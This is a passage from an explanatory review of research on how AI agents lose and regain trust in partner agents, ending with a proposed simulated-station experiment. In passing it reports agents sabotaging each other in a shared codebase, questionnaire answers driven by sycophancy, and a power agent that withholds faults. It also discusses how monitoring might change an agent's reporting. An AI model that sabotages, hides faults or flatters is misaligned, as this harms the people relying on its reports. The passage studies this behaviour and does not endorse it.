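The models also differed in whom they checked. After the early error, GPT-5.1 directed 48 percent of its checks at the scripted partner, up from 7 percent without memory, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's share rose from 3 to 28 percent. The two Claude models still directed about a quarter of their checks at the partner that had failed, the share expected if an agent checked all four puzzles equally. A life-support agent that spread its checks this way might respond to the power agent's omission by checking the repair agent more closely as well.

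### How slowly it came back

As the partner kept answering correctly, the models checked less again, but within the 11 games most did not return to the rate of checking they used with a perfect partner. They had reached that rate within a few games when the partner made no mistakes.

Slow recovery can be reasonable. Under the beta formula, a partner that has failed needs more successes than a new one to reach the same estimate, so an agent that applied the formula correctly would also regain trust more slowly than it first formed it. Chen's finding that trust recovers slowly therefore doesn't show that it recovers more slowly than the evidence justifies.

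The effect of timing is harder to defend. Chen compared a partner that failed in games 1 and 2 with one that failed in games 1 and 5. Sonnet aimed 57 percent of its checks at the first partner and 24 percent at the second, while Opus aimed 53 and 37 percent. The plain beta formula gives both partners the same estimate, 0.77, after 11 games. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, the partner that failed in games 1 and 2 gets a slightly higher estimate (0.80 compared with 0.79) because its failures are older. Both Claude models instead checked that partner more.

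Chen suggests that, after two failures in a row, the agents described their partner as unreliable in their summaries. Two failures together might also signal a bad spell that could return, though nine correct answers in a row should have been reassuring. The timing had almost no effect on the total number of checks. Sonnet made about 2.1 per game in both cases and Opus about 2.2 or 2.3, so the lasting suspicion showed mainly in where they checked.

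A good record before the failures helped a partner with some models but not with others. In the last three games, Opus aimed 39 percent of its checks at a partner that had failed in games 4 and 5, compared with 55 percent at one that had failed in games 1 and 2. The figures were 92 and 82 percent for GPT-5.1, and 43 and 21 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Chen takes this to mean that GPT-5.1's and Gemini's trust in a partner stays lower for longer when the partner betrays established trust. But the later failures were also more recent, which could explain the same result.

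### The danger of never trusting

Gemini 2.5 Flash checked most often and had the lowest survival rate. Across the schedules that included failures, 44 percent of its agents survived, compared with 84 percent for GPT-5.1, which checked least often. Almost all the Flash deaths were due to indecision, with 99 percent coming in rounds when nobody volunteered and 1 percent from a wrong password.

GPT-5.1 had the highest score and Flash the lowest under every schedule, but the order of the others changed. With a perfect partner, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 3.79 coins per agent, almost matching GPT-5.1's 3.80. When the partner failed in the first two games, Gemini's score fell to 1.92, below Sonnet's 2.71.

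These scores depend on the game's rules. An agent dies in every round without a volunteer, so waiting is as deadly as making a mistake. On a mission where waiting was safe and one wrong report could kill the whole crew, Flash's caution might be better.

Chen ran each schedule with failures only ten times per model, and the perfect-partner condition only five times. The puzzles were simple arithmetic. The scripted partner could not explain its errors or apologise, and checks did not change its behaviour. The study can therefore test only one kind of repair, a run of correct answers.

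### Stated trust and actual reliance

It would be much easier to ask an agent how far it trusts its partner than to count its checks. But Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2025), in *Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models*, found that the answers can mislead. They used pairs of agents running GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash or DeepSeek-V3, and tried to build one agent's trust in the other in three ways:

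- The two agents exchanged a few friendly messages.
- The researchers inserted a friendly conversation that they had written themselves.
- An instruction told the agent about an existing relationship, such as a long collaboration. Some of these agents also had the friendly exchange.

The researchers then measured trust in three ways. They gave the agent a questionnaire that psychologists developed for close relationships, which asked, for example, whether the partner was dependable. They asked the agent how much of a budget, from $10 to $100,000, it would invest with the partner. They also had the partner argue against the agent's usual answer to a contentious question. The partner used the same argument regardless of how the researchers had built trust.

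The friendly conversations led GPT-4o and Gemini to report more faith in their partner, but hardly changed DeepSeek's answers. Investments rose mainly for Gemini, while DeepSeek often invested less when the stakes were high. All the methods made the agents easier to persuade. Combining friendly messages with an instruction worked best for persuasion and worst for investment. Across all the variants, the different kinds of measure were either weakly related or strongly opposed.

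Buyl and colleagues suspect that the questionnaire partly measured sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. The questions were phrased as if the partner were asking them ("Have you found that I am thoroughly dependable"), which would encourage flattering answers. The behavioural measures also test different things. An agent that invests $100,000 risks losing it, but one that changes its mind about whether the Moon has an atmosphere risks nothing and may have heard a good argument.

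The study did not include a breach, and none of its methods gave the agent evidence that its partner was reliable. It supports the wary view's concern that friendly words can make an agent more credulous. It also gives the station's operators a reason to judge a repair by the life-support agent's checks and plans, whatever the agent reports about its trust.

### From GPT-4 to newer models

Early evidence suggested that a language model's trust might never recover after a single defection. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against a program that defected once and then always cooperated. GPT-4 never cooperated again after the defection. It defected throughout even when the researchers told it beforehand that the program would defect only once.

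GPT-4 may have defected to raise its score rather than to retaliate, since a player who knows that a game has ten rounds can always score more by defecting. But when Akata and colleagues told it that the other player sometimes made mistakes, it started cooperating again in round three.

Newer models vary widely in how often they cooperate after a partner defects. In the experiment in which Ufeoshi and colleagues let agents offer compensation, agents that learned they had cooperated while their partner defected cooperated again in the next round in 58 of 60 cases with GPT-5.5, 32 with Claude Opus 4.8, 21 with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 1 with Mistral Large 3.

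Some models recovered more easily when both agents had defected. In the experiment without compensation, pairs running GPT-5.5 or Gemini almost always cooperated after a mutual defection. With Claude, the agent that had lost out cooperated 76 percent of the time if its partner apologised and 46 percent if the partner did not, although the apology may not have caused the difference. A Claude agent that had defected alone apologised about 70 percent of the time if both agents had apologised in the previous round, but only 23 percent if it alone had.

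These games ended after one further choice, so they cannot show whether renewed cooperation would have lasted. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) describes a demonstration with a similar limit. Two agents each chose a number, and a higher number reduced the other's profit. When the researchers raised one agent's number to 5.625, the other retaliated with 5.0. When they cut the first agent's number to 2.5 in the next round, the other returned to 3.75. The paper calls the cut an apology, although it involved no verbal apology.

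Over longer periods, recovery depends on how much of the past an agent can see. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of seven open models play four games for up to 500 rounds. In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation declined as the visible history grew longer. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92 percent of the time when it could see the last two rounds, but 21 percent when it could see the last 80. The researchers think agents kept defecting in response to old defections they could still see. In the other ten combinations, agents cooperated at least 95 percent of the time, however much history they could see.

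To test whether the length of the history or its content was responsible, Liu and colleagues replaced 78 of the 80 visible rounds in one game with invented records of cooperation. The agents then cooperated much more. This is not a good way to repair trust, because it gives an agent false evidence about its partner. Showing the agent only recent rounds would be more honest, but an agent that saw only the last two rounds could not recognise a partner that failed every tenth round.

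Two agents with different memory limits can also recover at different speeds. When an agent that saw two rounds of history played one that saw 80, the one with the longer history cooperated less, by 28 percentage points with Llama 4 Scout. Asking models to write out their reasoning often made the decline in cooperation worse. In the most extreme case, it cut Llama 3.3 70B's cooperation rate from 100 percent to 7 percent. The reasoning often listed past defections, which may have made retaliation easier to justify.

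Developers can make models more forgiving. Liu and colleagues trained the small Mistral-7B model on reasoning that looked ahead to future rounds, and its cooperation in a trust game with 80 visible rounds rose from 35 to 100 percent. But almost all the training examples ended in cooperation, so the model may just have learned to cooperate more. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) reports that adjusting a model's internal activations as it ran made its responses in five games more forgiving, as rated by another model. Like deleting an agent's memory of a breach, such changes would restore reliance without giving the agent any new evidence about its partner.

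### How people forgive people and machines

Among people, the best way to repair trust depends on the kind of breach. *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, 2004) found that an apology restored more trust than a denial after an apparent failure of competence, but less after an apparent failure of integrity. If evidence of guilt emerged later, though, people who had apologised regained more trust than people who had denied the breach.

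In *Promises and Lies*, Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006) found that when a partner had let people down, a consistent series of trustworthy actions could restore their trust. A promise to change made recovery faster. If the partner had also deceived them, their trust never fully recovered, even after a promise, an apology and consistent good conduct.

Experiments on repairing people's trust in machines have had mixed results. The World Economic Forum's *Here's why we struggle to trust robots after a few mistakes* reports a study by Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert in which 240 people worked with a robot that made mistakes. After three mistakes, no apology, denial, explanation or promise fully restored trust. In *Evaluation of Failure Communication Strategies for Trust Repair in Human-AI Collaboration*, Klein, Wurm and colleagues (2026) had people build LEGO cars with advice from an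 AI assistant. People trusted the assistant more when it admitted its mistakes, and early admissions tended to work better.

The closest human parallel to the station is *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025). In its computer game, 38 people fought fires alongside a robot that at one point refused to come and help. The players couldn't see that it was helping someone else leave the building. Half received only the message "I'm busy", and the other half learned the reason. Everyone rated their trust in the robot from 1 to 10.

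| | Before the refusal | Just after | End of game |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reason given | 8.1 | 4.3 | 6.2 |
| Reason given | 8.0 | 4.7 | 7.9 |

The explanation barely reduced the first drop in trust, but trust then recovered almost completely. An operator who looked only at the immediate effect would have thought the explanation useless.

Webb and colleagues also summarise an earlier experiment with a robot that departed from a person's directions. Trust recovered best when the robot blamed outside factors and worst when it admitted a failure of integrity. That pattern would help the power agent regain trust, because an instruction really did cause its omission, but a dishonest agent could give the same excuse.

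None of these results transfers directly to two AI systems. An apology can embarrass the person who makes it, but a language model has no obvious equivalent to embarrassment. People treat dishonesty as a sign of lasting character, but a model's operators can change how honestly it reports by changing its instructions, and they can edit its memory or replace it overnight. The robot in Webb and colleagues' study followed a set route and had no trust of its own, whereas each station agent may doubt the other. The study's main results are also ratings, and stated trust was a poor guide to behaviour in Buyl and colleagues' experiments.

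Chen compares the models' slow recovery with people's tendency to give bad impressions more weight than good ones. The resemblance doesn't show that the cause is the same. Models might have learned the pattern from human writing, or models and people might both be responding sensibly, because a failure is strong evidence about a partner that usually succeeds.

### The missing experiment

A better experiment would have two AI systems work together until one actually let the other down, and then compare ways to repair trust. Both systems would be able to learn and change their behaviour. In Chen's game the partner followed a script, and Ufeoshi and colleagues only told their agents that a breach had occurred. The agents in Anthropic's shared codebase did apologise for real sabotage, but they were in conflict over incompatible instructions rather than working on a shared job.

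A simulated station would suit the purpose. The life-support agent could spend energy to check the fault detector's log, and the power agent would have an instruction to withhold unconfirmed faults. Once the life-support agent had discovered an omission, the researchers would assign one of four responses at random:

- The power agent does nothing to repair the breach.
- It apologises and promises to report every fault.
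- It gives up part of its own energy reserve, which makes its later work harder.
- It provides proof, by showing its current instructions and letting the detector write directly to a shared log.

In half of the runs, the operators would also withdraw the instruction that caused the omission. In the other half, the instruction would stay in force, and the proof would show this. The researchers would count the life-support agent's checks over many later reports. A good repair would reduce the checks only when the operators had withdrawn the instruction. If an apology reduced them equally in both halves, it would have made the crew less safe by making the life-support agent more credulous.

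Random assignment shows how each response affects the agent that receives it, but a sacrifice is a sign of good intentions only when the agent has chosen to make it. The researchers would therefore need a second set of runs, in which the power agent chose its own response, to see which choices predicted honest reporting afterwards. Ufeoshi and colleagues' agents chose their own responses, so the results bear on which choices predict honest reporting but not on how each response affects the agent that receives it.

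Ten runs per condition would be too few. If 60 percent of pairs recover after an apology and 80 percent after proof, the researchers would need about 80 runs of each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Testing four responses, each with and without the instruction, would take about 640 runs for a single pair of models. The researchers should then repeat the experiment with copies of one model and with models from different developers, because existing results vary so much between models.

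The runs should continue after the life-support agent starts checking less often. The power agent's operators might then issue a new instruction that causes a second omission, so the researchers could see how soon the life-support agent notices. The researchers should also record what the power agent does while the life-support agent is checking it closely. If it starts reporting less, the checks could be causing the behaviour they are meant to catch.
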